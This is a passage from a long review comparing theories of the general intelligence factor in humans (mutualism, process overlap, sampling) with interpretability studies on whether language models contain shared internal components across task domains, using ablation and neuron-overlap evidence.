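An ability therefore ends up at its own limit plus the help it receives. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were unrelated to one another, and every *M* was 0.05. For an average person, *x* = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × *x*, so each ability reaches 12, four times its own limit. Anyone with a few unusually high limits improves at everything, because those abilities help all the rest. The correlations between abilities were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. Without the help, the correlations were close to zero.

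The simulated people had no general ability. One person could do well overall because of a high limit for memory, and another because of a high limit for language. The general factor summarised their final levels without causing them.

The account's main strength is that it explains how intelligence develops. Tests in the first three years of life barely predict a person's scores at 18, and tests taken later in childhood predict them better. In the model, starting levels have no effect on final levels, so early scores should predict little. There is also some direct evidence that abilities help each other grow. People with larger vocabularies later improve more in abstract reasoning, and better reasoners gain more vocabulary.

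The weak point is the table of *M* values, which the modellers chose rather than measured. The positive manifold survived a good deal of variation in these values, even when about a fifth of the links were harmful. But the average strength of the links matters a lot. If 16 abilities all help one another equally, they grow without limit once *M* reaches 1/15 (about 0.067), which isn't far above the 0.05 in the simulation. Van der Maas and colleagues recognise that unlimited growth is unrealistic and cite work suggesting that a little random variation prevents it.

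Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues object in *More Than "Just 1 g"?* (2026) that the account puts all abilities on the same level and so misses the hierarchy of broad and narrow abilities. The 2006 simulations partly answer this objection, because they produced four group factors with a general factor above them when abilities strengthened other abilities in their own group more than those outside it.

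### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway observe that people seem to use largely separate abilities for different tests, yet the differences between people are largely general. They propose that most tests also need *executive processes*, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a tempting wrong answer. For example, the obvious next number in the series 2, 4, 8 is 16. If the only options are 9, 12, 14 and 20, a test-taker has to abandon 16 before finding a rule that gives 14 (add 2, then 4, then 6). A puzzle made of shapes can require the same restraint, so scores on the two tests will correlate even though only one uses numbers.

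A question may call on several *domains*, such as executive, verbal and spatial processing. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = product over domains of e^*s* / (1 + e^*s*)

where *s*, the person's strength in a domain, is the sum of *a*(*θ* − *b*) over the processes the question needs there. *θ* is the person's level on one process, *b* is how demanding the question is in that domain, and *a* is how sharply it separates strong people from weak ones. The expression e^*s* / (1 + e^*s*) turns any strength into a probability between 0 and 1.

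Strengths add up within a domain, so a good process can make up for a poor one there, but probabilities multiply across domains, so strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. For example, someone with a strength of 4 in the verbal domain and −1 in the executive domain has probabilities of 0.98 and 0.27, which give a 0.26 chance of a correct answer. Even perfect verbal ability would only raise that chance to 0.27. If the two strengths added up to 3, as they would within a single domain, the chance would be 0.95. In Thomson's model, by contrast, a great many elements add up.

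This multiplication explains why the general factor should be stronger among people with weak executive processes. They fail many different questions for the same reason, which hides their other strengths and makes their scores on different tests more alike. When executive processes are good enough, scores depend more on specific abilities.

The neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues observed such a failure in experiments where participants watched two streams of letters and digits, read out the letters from one, and had to follow a sign telling them which stream to watch next. People more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test almost always failed to act on the sign, though they could repeat the instruction afterwards. People above average hardly ever failed. Tests of working memory, which depend heavily on executive processes, correlate with IQ at up to 0.80, while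 very simple tasks correlate with it at less than 0.30.

On this account, *g* results from the correlations and doesn't cause them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) treat IQ as an index of specific abilities, much as a measure of socioeconomic status combines income and education without causing either.

*A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016) argues that process overlap theory extends *g* theory instead of opposing it. The dispute is partly about words, because a small set of processes that nearly every test needs is close to what many people mean by general ability. It becomes factual if the processes can vary independently, because two people could then have the same *g* but fail a test for different reasons.

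Vocabulary is harder to explain, because vocabulary tests have some of the highest loadings even though knowing what a word means takes little executive effort. People with better executive processes may learn more words over the years, but Sarraf and colleagues point out that the most thorough test of a similar idea, that better reasoning leads to more knowledge, didn't support it.

### Evidence from human brains

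Some brain regions are active during many kinds of task. Duncan and Owen (2000) reviewed 20 imaging studies and found that verbal and spatial tasks engaged very similar parts of the frontal lobes. Duncan calls these regions, together with parts of the parietal lobes, the *multiple-demand* system. Averaging scans from many people could make neighbouring but separate regions look like one, so Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013) examined people individually on seven tasks, including mental arithmetic and verbal and spatial memory. They still found overlapping activity in the multiple-demand regions.

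A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Brain injuries are better evidence of which regions a task needs, as ablation is for the parts of a language model. Kovacs and Conway report a study by Woolgar and colleagues (2010) of patients with *lesions*, or areas of damaged tissue. Damage to particular frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of 6.5 IQ points on reasoning tests, while the same amount of damage elsewhere in the brain predicted a loss of 1 point. Each region contributed independently to the loss, which suggests that several mechanisms are involved. Gläscher and colleagues (2010) linked lower general intelligence to damage in frontal and parietal regions and in the white matter connecting them.

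*Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* used data from 402 patients. The damage associated with low *g* matched the damage associated with poor working memory, but not that associated with other specific abilities. The resulting map predicted *g* in 101 new stroke patients with a correlation of 0.42, which leaves more than 80% of the variance unexplained. Lab Manager describes a study of 227 patients with brain tumours or strokes, in which damage to the right frontal lobe was the main cause of poor abstract reasoning. The researchers assessed reasoning with a single test, so the result can't show whether the damage also affected other abilities.

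Damage outside the frontal lobes often has narrow effects. Some patients lose spatial abilities and keep verbal ones, and others show the reverse. Even frontal damage that severely impairs reasoning can leave vocabulary and general knowledge intact. Neurologists once believed that frontal damage didn't lower IQ, because their tests relied too much on knowledge. If every test relied partly on one ability, damaging that ability should lower all the scores, but there is little evidence of an injury that does this. This is less of a problem for explanations based on a shared property such as speed, because an injury can destroy one ability without slowing the rest.

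In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) used brain lesions to compare the accounts. They found that lesions cause local deficits. They judged this to be consistent with Thomson's sampling model and with a *bifactor* model, in which each test depends separately on *g* and on a narrower group factor, but inconsistent with mutualism and process overlap.

Mutualism faces a difficulty because it implies that damage to one ability should spread to the others. In the simulation with 16 abilities, removing one would eventually lower the average of the other 15 from 12 to 10, if the abilities continued to depend on one another. A defender could reply that the equation describes how abilities grow in childhood, and that an adult may keep an ability after losing whatever helped to build it. This seems reasonable, but it means that lesions in adults can't provide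 much support for mutualism either.

The case against process overlap is weaker. The theory predicts narrow deficits after damage to specific processes and broad ones after damage to executive processes. Woolgar's results fit this fairly well, and Kovacs and Conway cite the narrow deficits as evidence for their theory. Frontal damage that spares vocabulary is harder to explain, though it would make sense if vocabulary depends on executive processes only while a person is learning the words.

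The sampling account is the hardest to judge. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck thought local deficits after brain injury counted against it, while Protzko and Colom think they support it. Who is right depends on where the elements are in the brain. If each test's elements are scattered, an injury should slightly lower many scores, but if the elements for similar tests are close together, an injury can remove one ability and leave the others. Thomson allowed for groups of linked elements but never specified their location.

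Overall, the human evidence fits a limited set of widely used processes alongside many specialised ones better than it fits a single ability. But lesion evidence alone doesn't show why healthy people differ.

### What the accounts predict inside a language model

Krakauer relates the dispute between Spearman and Thomson to language models. Krakauer considers the general factor closer to a real general mechanism if benchmark scores correlate because models share an architecture or a way of learning, and closer to a statistical summary if they correlate because models learn from similar text or because later models are better. A shared architecture alone wouldn't explain the correlation, though, because a common cause has to vary between models, as the quality of training does.

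| Account | Effect of ablation | What makes one model better than another |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause: one ability | Ablating one small set of components damages performance on every kind of task. | Those components work better. |
| Common cause: a shared property | Different tasks depend on different components, and no small set serves them all. | Nearly all components are better, for example because they are more precise. |
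| Sampling | Ablating a few components has small effects on the tasks that use them, and no component is crucial to all. | More of the many small components work well, and tasks that share more of them have more closely correlated scores. |
| Mutualism | Components can be specialised by the end of training. | Early progress on one skill speeds up the learning of others, so holding one back during training slows the rest. |
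| Process overlap | Ablating a few general components, such as those that keep track of a goal, damages many tasks, while ablating others damages only one kind. | The general components fail less often, and strength in a specific skill can't make up for their failures. |

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model. Kovacs and Conway themselves accept that mutualism and a shared property such as white-matter quality may contribute to *g* alongside process overlap. Researchers can test mutualism more directly in language models than in people, because they can train the same model twice and withhold one kind of material the second time.

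## What would count as a general factor inside a model

Before looking at experiments on model internals, we need to settle what would count as finding an internal general factor, a structure that serves many kinds of task and whose strength helps to explain how well a model does on all of them. The structure could be a set of attention heads, a group of neurons or a direction in the residual stream. Its strength is a measure of how well it does its job. Researchers have to take that measure from the model's internals, because a strength inferred from benchmark scores would correlate with those scores automatically. A structure has to pass four tests:

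- **Shared use:** tasks of different kinds use the structure.
- **Causal breadth:** disabling it harms many kinds of task, and harms them more than a random disturbance of the same size does.
- **Covariation:** models in which it is stronger score higher across tasks, or one model scores higher at the stages of training when it is stronger.
- **More than infrastructure:** its quality grades performance instead of merely permitting output. If a researcher makes the structure slightly better or worse in a finished model, scores on many kinds of task go slightly up or down.

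The tasks should differ in format as well as subject. If they were all multiple-choice, the attention heads that pick the answer's letter would easily pass the first two tests.

The tests overlap. If a structure's quality affects how well a model does many tasks, disabling it will normally harm those tasks, but causal breadth is worth testing separately because disabling a component is much easier than improving one. Testing for shared use helps check the results of disabling a component (ablation), which can disrupt tasks that never needed it. All four tests are matters of degree, so a structure that served eight out of ten kinds of task would still be fairly general.

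### Ten specialists and a router

Suppose a company sells ten unrelated AI systems, one for chemistry, one for translation and so on, and a router sends each question to the right one. The systems share no weights, and the company trains each on its own material. But it always divides its budget equally among them, so a bigger budget makes all ten larger. Every extra million dollars adds 5 points to the chemistry score, 3 points to the translation score and a fixed number to each of the others. Across versions built on different budgets, every pair of scores then correlates at exactly 1, and the first principal component explains 100% of the variance.

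No mechanism inside the product corresponds to this factor. Disabling the chemistry system lowers only the chemistry score. The system passes the covariation test, because versions with a better chemistry system are also better at translation, but it fails the other three. Every question passes through the router and nothing works without it, but it is the same in every version, so it can't explain why one version is better than another. If the company also made the router more accurate each year, that would raise all ten scores, and the router would start to look like a general factor.

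Real language models use the same weights for many tasks, so they aren't ten separate systems. But a larger budget usually buys better data and more training as well as a bigger model, so adjusting for size alone, as Kearns did, doesn't remove the problem.

### A mechanism that never varies

Suppose every developer copies the same reasoning mechanism from a published design. It contributes 50 points to a model's score on every task, and the remaining points come from separate skills that vary independently from model to model. Ablating the mechanism lowers every model's score on every task by 50 points, and damaging it slightly lowers every score by a few points. But adding 50 points to every score doesn't change the correlations between tasks, which are zero because the separate skills are independent, so a researcher with only the scores would find no general factor.

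This mechanism passes every test except covariation, which it fails only because of the models being compared. It doesn't exist at the start of training, so comparing different stages of training would show scores rising as it forms. For this reason, the covariation test allows training stages as well as finished models. But passing the test that way proves little by itself, because much else in a network improves over the same period.

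### Differences between people and causes within a person

Psychologists have long argued about whether a factor found by comparing people describes anything inside a person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that it need not. For example, they think the claim that Einstein would have scored lower on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent compares him with somebody else, rather than describing a cause inside him. The factor model gives each person a fixed position on *g*, and a fixed position can't covary with that person's answers, so the model provides no evidence that it causes them.

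They also imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, recognises the Fibonacci series and writes 13, but none of these steps is intelligence itself. Differences between people must come from processes like these, though the process responsible may differ from person to person.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues showed this with simulations in which individuals had different factor structures, with one factor for some, two for others and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between individuals very well, even when most individuals had a different structure. The pattern between individuals is sure to match the pattern within each one only if the process is *ergodic*, which here means that every individual follows the same statistical model and that this model doesn't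 change over time. We can't safely assume either condition for people, and a language model in training violates the second because training is meant to change the model.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger gives the best reply. He argues that if a variable causes differences in a population, it must be a cause in some part of that population, and ultimately in some person. So if differences in *g* cause differences in scores, changing John's *g* must change John's scores. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, answers that John's position on *g* is only his standing relative to other people, which can change while John stays the same. In the same way, Vincenzo Nibali would have lost the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France if somebody else had ridden faster.

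This answer is logically sound, but it doesn't help anyone looking for a mechanism. Borsboom himself finds the purely comparative reading unsatisfying, and accepts that under this reading it hardly makes sense to search for the neural basis of a trait. Researchers who look for a general factor inside a language model are likewise committed to Weinberger's stronger claim and have to test it.

Height illustrates the test. A shorter person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person, so a change in one person's height has the same effect as a height difference between two people. Borsboom and colleagues accept that intelligence could be a cause within a person if it worked like this, but nobody knows how to raise a person's *g* without changing anything else.

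Language models are easier to experiment on. If a structure is stronger in model A than in model B, a researcher could strengthen it in B to A's level and see whether B's scores on many kinds of task rise towards A's. This is the strictest form of the fourth test. Weakening the structure in A would be easier but less convincing, because almost any damage to a model lowers its scores.

### Parts whose loss ruins everything

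The *embedding layer* is the table that turns each token into a vector. Every task uses it, and without it the model has no input, so it fully passes the tests of shared use and causal breadth. But its job is to give the later layers distinguishable vectors, and once it does that well enough, how well the model reasons depends on those layers.

A much smaller part can be just as necessary. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's about seven billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70% to 35%, and it wrote gibberish. Removing 7,000 of the other largest weights lowered the average by less than one percentage point. When the model was given "Summer is hot. Winter is", its top choice for the next word changed from "cold", at 81% probability, to "the", at 9%, after the single weight was removed.

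Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in 2024 from five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models they chose weights by size alone, and removing those had no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse isn't universal, but Yu and colleagues find such weights by looking for spikes in activity, so the second group may have extreme weights that a search by size missed. The damage was also uneven. In OLMo-7B, *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 4,400-fold, while accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73% to 61%.

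Part of the extreme weight's effect in Llama-7B comes from a huge value it creates in the residual stream, called a *massive activation*. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports at most four of these in Llama 2 7B among the roughly 40,000 values that a layer passes on for a short sentence. The largest was about 10,000 times the median. Setting the massive activations to zero cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average over 100 other texts left it at 68.94%.

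The two standard forms of ablation give opposite results for massive activations. The model needs large values in those places, but the values carry almost no information about the question. Massive activations didn't form in models that had adjustable constants built into their attention heads before training.

This experiment doesn't settle the matter, because a value that stays constant from prompt to prompt could still be higher in better models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a series of models with seven billion weights each, changing one part of the training setup at a time. They also measured *attention sinks*, the tendency of attention heads to put much of their attention on one token, usually the first, regardless of its content.

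| Change to the recipe | Largest activation | Attention sinks | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |
| No penalty on large weights | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 1,447 | 18.6% | 11.8 |
| Extra rescaling of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| A gate on the output of attention heads | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |

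The largest activation varies 60-fold with no clear relation to perplexity, so massive activations fail the covariation test as well as the fourth test. In the top four rows, models with more attention sinks always predict text better. But adding the gate nearly eliminates the sinks and leaves perplexity about the same, so the sinks themselves weren't causing the better predictions. The gate may serve the same function in another way. Perplexity is also only one measure of ability, and a battery of different tasks would be a stronger test.

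The fourth test can be applied more directly to the extreme weights. Yu and colleagues multiplied these weights by factors from 0 to 3. Removing them was disastrous, but the best setting above their normal value improved accuracy only very slightly. Ablation compares a normal model with one that lacks the part entirely, which is true of no working model. Working models differ from one another within a range where changing these weights hardly affects accuracy.

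There is some evidence that massive activations do more than keep the model running. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that these activations grow during training at about the same time as the model becomes more resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes in its token vectors. They argue that a very large value keeps the inputs to neurons away from the points where a small change would alter the neurons' behaviour. In Pythia 160M, zeroing six of these activations cut accuracy from 41% to 21% and the share of predictions that survived an attack from 6.6% to 1.0%. Part of that second fall may reflect a badly damaged model. Even if the explanation is right, resistance to attack differs from doing well on many kinds of task.

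### What each account expects

Krakauer notes that no single capacity causes the correlations under the sampling, mutualism or process-overlap accounts. The four tests also distinguish process overlap from the other two, because it predicts several structures that could each pass the tests at least in part.

For each account, the table below applies the four tests to the best candidate we would expect to find among small sets of components in a finished model. Under both the mutualism and shared-property accounts, a specialised component can pass the covariation test without serving other tasks, so we can't use the four tests to tell these two accounts apart.

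| Account | Shared use | Causal breadth | Covariation | More than infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: one ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common cause: a shared property | No | No | Yes | No, since improving one component helps only its own tasks |
| Sampling | Partly, since each element serves some tasks | Very weak | Weak for any one element | Very weak |
| Mutualism | No | No | Yes | No, once training is over |
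| Process overlap | Yes, for several processes | Yes | Yes, in part for each process | Yes, until a process is good enough for the task |

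## Shared and separate components across tasks

If a language model has an internal general factor, different kinds of tasks must use some of the same components. Researchers look for these shared components by identifying which ones matter for each task and comparing the lists. They find that all kinds of tasks need the same large components, such as the full set of neurons in a layer, but mostly rely on different individual neurons. Most of these comparisons use a method that misses components that do the same thing on every prompt, and those may be the most general ones.

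### Early evidence of reuse

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) compared the attention heads that GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, uses for two tasks. In one, the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Anna gave a coin to" and has to supply "Tom". The other is about the colours of objects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that the two tasks had 78% of the heads in common. Both tasks involve picking the right item out of the prompt, so this is reuse between similar tasks.

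Todd and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that teach a task by example, such as a list of words each followed by its opposite. A small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a *task vector* or *function vector*. Adding this vector to the model's activity on a new prompt can make the model perform the task there. Different tasks have different vectors, so the vector for opposites isn't general. The heads could still be general if the same ones carry the vectors for many tasks.

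Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) compared tasks about language itself, such as grammar and word meaning, with tasks that use language to reason or recall facts, and found some separation between the two. But the second group combines several abilities that rely on different networks in the human brain.

### Separate neurons for separate domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) divides the tasks more finely. It tests six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain, which for formal reasoning is the multiple-demand system.

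Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. One arithmetic pair is "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". In one social pair, somebody either praises or shames a classmate in front of the class, and the model has to say how the classmate feels. For each neuron, Han and colleagues calculated

score = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative prompt) × gradient

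The *gradient* is how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change per unit change in the neuron's activity. The score approximates the result of activation patching without a separate run for each of the million or more neurons in a model. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

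They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either list. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Because the lists are equally long, two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Random lists would share 0.1%, so tasks in different domains share nearly 60 times as many neurons as chance would predict, although some of the excess arises because the important neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers.

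Han and colleagues tested whether the listed neurons affect behaviour by replacing the activity of one task's top neurons while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
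|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The pattern held in all six models, although the difference between the last two columns could be due to chance in only one domain, social reasoning. The four domains look more like the group factors of human intelligence research than like *g*.

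The loss of 25.9 points overstates how much the model depends on these neurons. Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its value on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the formal-reasoning neurons' activity this way lowered performance on other formal tasks by 33 points, while setting it to its average lowered performance by 8 points and setting it to zero by 6. With either of these last two methods, the losses in other domains were below 1 point, so the contrast between domains remains.

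Tasks in the same domain also tend to have similar prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks, for instance, use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues therefore tried to predict the overlap between tasks from the similarity of their prompts. Being in the same domain still had an effect, but it was estimated at only 0.14 when they measured similarity with a model of sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with cruder measures.

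They also ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It got both prompts in a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks but less than 10% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning, usually because it preferred the same answer to both. Its neurons overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, the ratio was only 1.6. If the wording of the prompts alone produced the four clusters, they should have appeared in GPT-2 as well. This is useful evidence against that explanation, but the score has very little to measure when a model answers both prompts identically.

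### What paired prompts leave out

If a neuron is equally active on both prompts, the difference in the formula is zero, so the neuron scores zero however much the answer depends on it. Suppose one neuron has an activity of 4 on both arithmetic prompts because both require subtraction. Another has an activity of 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second because a digit has changed. If their gradients are 2 and 0.5, the first neuron scores 0 and the second scores 1. The first neuron could never rank in the top 0.1% by score, even though switching it off might ruin the answer.

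The general components that the process-overlap account predicts, such as one that keeps track of the goal, may well behave like the first neuron, because they could do the same job on both prompts in a pair. The main ablation experiment would also miss neurons that are equally active on both prompts, because swapping in activity from the alternative prompt hardly changes them. Setting neurons to zero avoids this problem, but Han and colleagues did this only to neurons that the score had already selected.

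The blind spot is only partial. Some pairs change the instruction, for example from sorting numbers in ascending order to descending order, so neurons that represent the instruction can score highly on those pairs. A general mechanism would also be visible if it carried different content on the two prompts in a pair.

The study has other limits that could hide shared components. It covers neurons but not attention heads. It also scores activity only at the last token before the answer, so it misses neurons that help the model process the question. Finally, the model answers immediately, without the long written reasoning that recent models use on hard problems.

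Even by this score, the separation is strongest among the highest-ranked neurons. With the top 5% of neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but random lists of this length would overlap by only about 2.6%. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% lowered scores by 43 points on tasks in the same domain and by 17 points on tasks in other domains. Han and colleagues report no comparison with replacing a random 5% of neurons, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point drop reflects shared machinery and how much would follow from replacing any set of neurons that large.

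### Scoring neurons without pairs

*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores neurons without paired prompts. The score measures how far the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream points in the same direction as the combined output of all neurons in the layer, and it favours neurons that contribute steadily from one token to the next. A neuron that is equally active on every prompt can therefore score highly.

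Wang and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons for mathematics problems, Python problems and Wikipedia text. Of the neurons on any list, 8.5% were on all three. When Han and colleagues used the top 1%, two lists from different domains overlapped by 4.7%. A neuron is less likely to be on three lists than on two, so Wang and colleagues found more sharing, as we would expect if paired prompts miss general neurons. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, and a neuron can contribute steadily to a layer's output without helping the model get the right answer.

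For attention, the three lists overlapped by 26.4%. The units here were single output channels, the individual numbers that a layer's heads produce, so this doesn't mean the tasks share a quarter of their heads.

One of Wang and colleagues' comparison methods is almost the same as Han's score, but it multiplies the gradient by a neuron's activity instead of by the difference in activity between two prompts. They used it to find the five highest-scoring neurons for Python problems in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, and set those 180 neurons to zero. In another experiment, they used their own score to select 1% of the neurons in each layer, or about 3,500 in total, after excluding neurons that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text.

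| Benchmark | Unaltered model | 180 neurons set to zero (activity × gradient) | About 3,500 neurons set to zero (own score, general ones excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python) | 82% | 10% | 3% |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 84% | 5% | 1% |
| MATH-500 | 94% | 2% | 85% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 87% | 1% | 75% |
| MMLU-Redux (many subjects) | 81% | 15% | 82% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45% | 15% | 53% |

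The 180 neurons are about 0.05% of the total, yet scores on every benchmark collapsed without them. They easily pass the test of causal breadth, while the neurons that Han and colleagues found with paired prompts showed nothing comparable. Part of the difference may come from the benchmarks, since small errors at each token can build up over a long solution but not over a one-word answer.

These neurons are probably infrastructure, though. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, and a score of 15% suggests that the damaged model often failed to give a usable answer. The neurons may be the ones that produce massive activations. Researchers could check by fixing them at their average values, which was harmless for the massive activations in Llama 2.

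The last column is good evidence of specialisation. Switching off almost 20 times as many neurons nearly eliminated correct Python code, but mathematics scores fell by 9 to 12 points and scores on the two tests of general and scientific knowledge did not fall. Such selectivity would be useful for removing a hazardous ability. However, a low score doesn't always mean the ability is gone. In a smaller experiment with five neurons per layer, HumanEval+ fell from 84% to zero while MBPP+ fell only from 82% to 74%. Both test Python, so the model may have lost the ability to format its answers as HumanEval+ requires.

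Attention channels look less specialised than neurons. In OLMo-3.1-32B, switching off the top 1% of neurons for mathematics lowered the competition score from 80% to 14%, but switching off the top 1% of attention channels lowered it only to 77%. In both cases, Wang and colleagues first excluded the units that ranked highly on Wikipedia text. They suggest that the important attention channels are useful for many kinds of text, so excluding the general ones leaves little that is specific to mathematics.

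### Large parts and small parts

Li and Subramani compared large and small components in five models with two to four billion weights. They used six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, choosing the right name, looking up a colour, and easy and hard school science questions. For each task they found a *circuit*, the set of components that matter most for it, once with attention heads and whole *MLP blocks* (each containing all the neurons in a layer) and again with single neurons. A component belonged to a task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples.

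| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between the circuits of two tasks | 56% on average | 19% or less, except between the two science tasks |
| Extra points lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 | 29.4 |

Removing the circuit for addition lowers a model's performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions does, when the circuits are made up of attention heads and blocks. When they are made up of neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowers performance on it far more than removing another task's circuit.

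Both results can be true because an MLP block contains so many neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, each block has 8,192. If two tasks each need 80 of them, chosen independently, they will share fewer than one on average. Removing the block disables the neurons for both tasks, while removing the 80 neurons for one task hardly affects the other.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, half of the model's 28. The circuit for addition contained all 28, and we would expect a model to fail at almost anything without its MLP blocks. Li and Subramani tried to control for this general damage by also removing random components from outside the circuit, matched by type and number. But where a circuit contains most or all of the MLP blocks, too few remain for a fair comparison. The heavy sharing at the component level is therefore weak evidence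 of a general mechanism.

The other three shared components are attention heads. One is an attention sink, which puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. Another divides its attention between that marker and the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. The third puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, more than almost any other head in the model. It attends mainly to whatever matters for the task, such as the digits in an addition or the names in a sentence. This head looks more like part of a general mechanism than any other component in the study. But Li and Subramani didn't remove it on its own, so nobody knows whether the tasks depend on it.

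Neuron circuits have a different weakness. Typically, only 3.9% of the neurons that matter for one example belong to the task's circuit, so even two additions rely on largely different neurons. Low overlap between addition and science questions is therefore weaker evidence that the two tasks use separate components. Han and colleagues reduce this instability by summing scores over about a thousand pairs per task, but their lists could still combine neurons that matter for different examples.

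The components identified for a task also depend heavily on the method used to find them. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods, both based on paired prompts. At the level of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56%. The contrast between large and small components appeared with both methods.

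A general mechanism, such as a shared workspace in the residual stream, might also be spread over many neurons, so that no single neuron would reveal it. Li and Subramani looked for something like this in Gemma-2-2B using *features*, which are directions in the residual stream that a second network learns to pick out. Feature circuits were about as task-specific as neuron circuits. However, they scored only features whose activity differed between the two prompts, which excluded any that were equally active on both.

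### One head, several jobs

Two tasks can also use the same head for different purposes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told models whether A linked to B, B to C, and A to C. Using the same three facts, they asked either whether the route from A through B to C was complete or whether A linked directly to C. When they nudged the output of one head in Falcon-H1-1.5B, its effect on a later head was negative for the first question and slightly positive for the second, and its effect on another head more than doubled.

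They also used task vectors to change a model's task without changing the prompt. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they subtracted the model's average activity when it had to report the first fact from its average activity when it had to report the second. They added this difference at an early layer when the instruction asked for the first fact, and subtracted it when the instruction asked for the second. On all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers, each model gave the answer for the fact that the instruction hadn't asked about. Random changes to the activity never altered the answer.

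The same heads now responded to different information. Although the instruction still asked for the first fact, the second fact's share of the response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in two of Gemma's heads, and by 69 and 92 points in two of Qwen's. But restoring any one of these heads to its original output reversed less than 2% of the change in the model's preference between the answers. No single head was crucial, and most heads in the later layers had also switched to the second fact.

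Because these heads can read whatever the task requires, they are more interesting candidates for a general mechanism than heads with a fixed job. But this flexibility also makes the covariation test harder to apply. A head that is good at finding digits isn't necessarily good at finding names, so researchers would have to measure how well it works on each task separately. All of the questions were also about the same three links, so the experiment can't show whether the heads have a similar role in other tasks, such as translation.

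### Applying the four tests

| Candidate | Shared use | Causal breadth | More than infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared MLP blocks | Yes | Yes, but removing so many blocks would harm almost any task | Unclear, since a block mixes general and specialised neurons |
| The head in Llama-3.2-3B that attends to task content | Yes, on six tasks | Untested | Untested |
| The 180 neurons in Qwen3-4B | Probably, though Wang and colleagues selected them on Python problems alone | Yes | Probably not |
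| The top neurons for each of Han's domains | Mostly within one domain | Mostly within one domain | Probably, but only for one domain |

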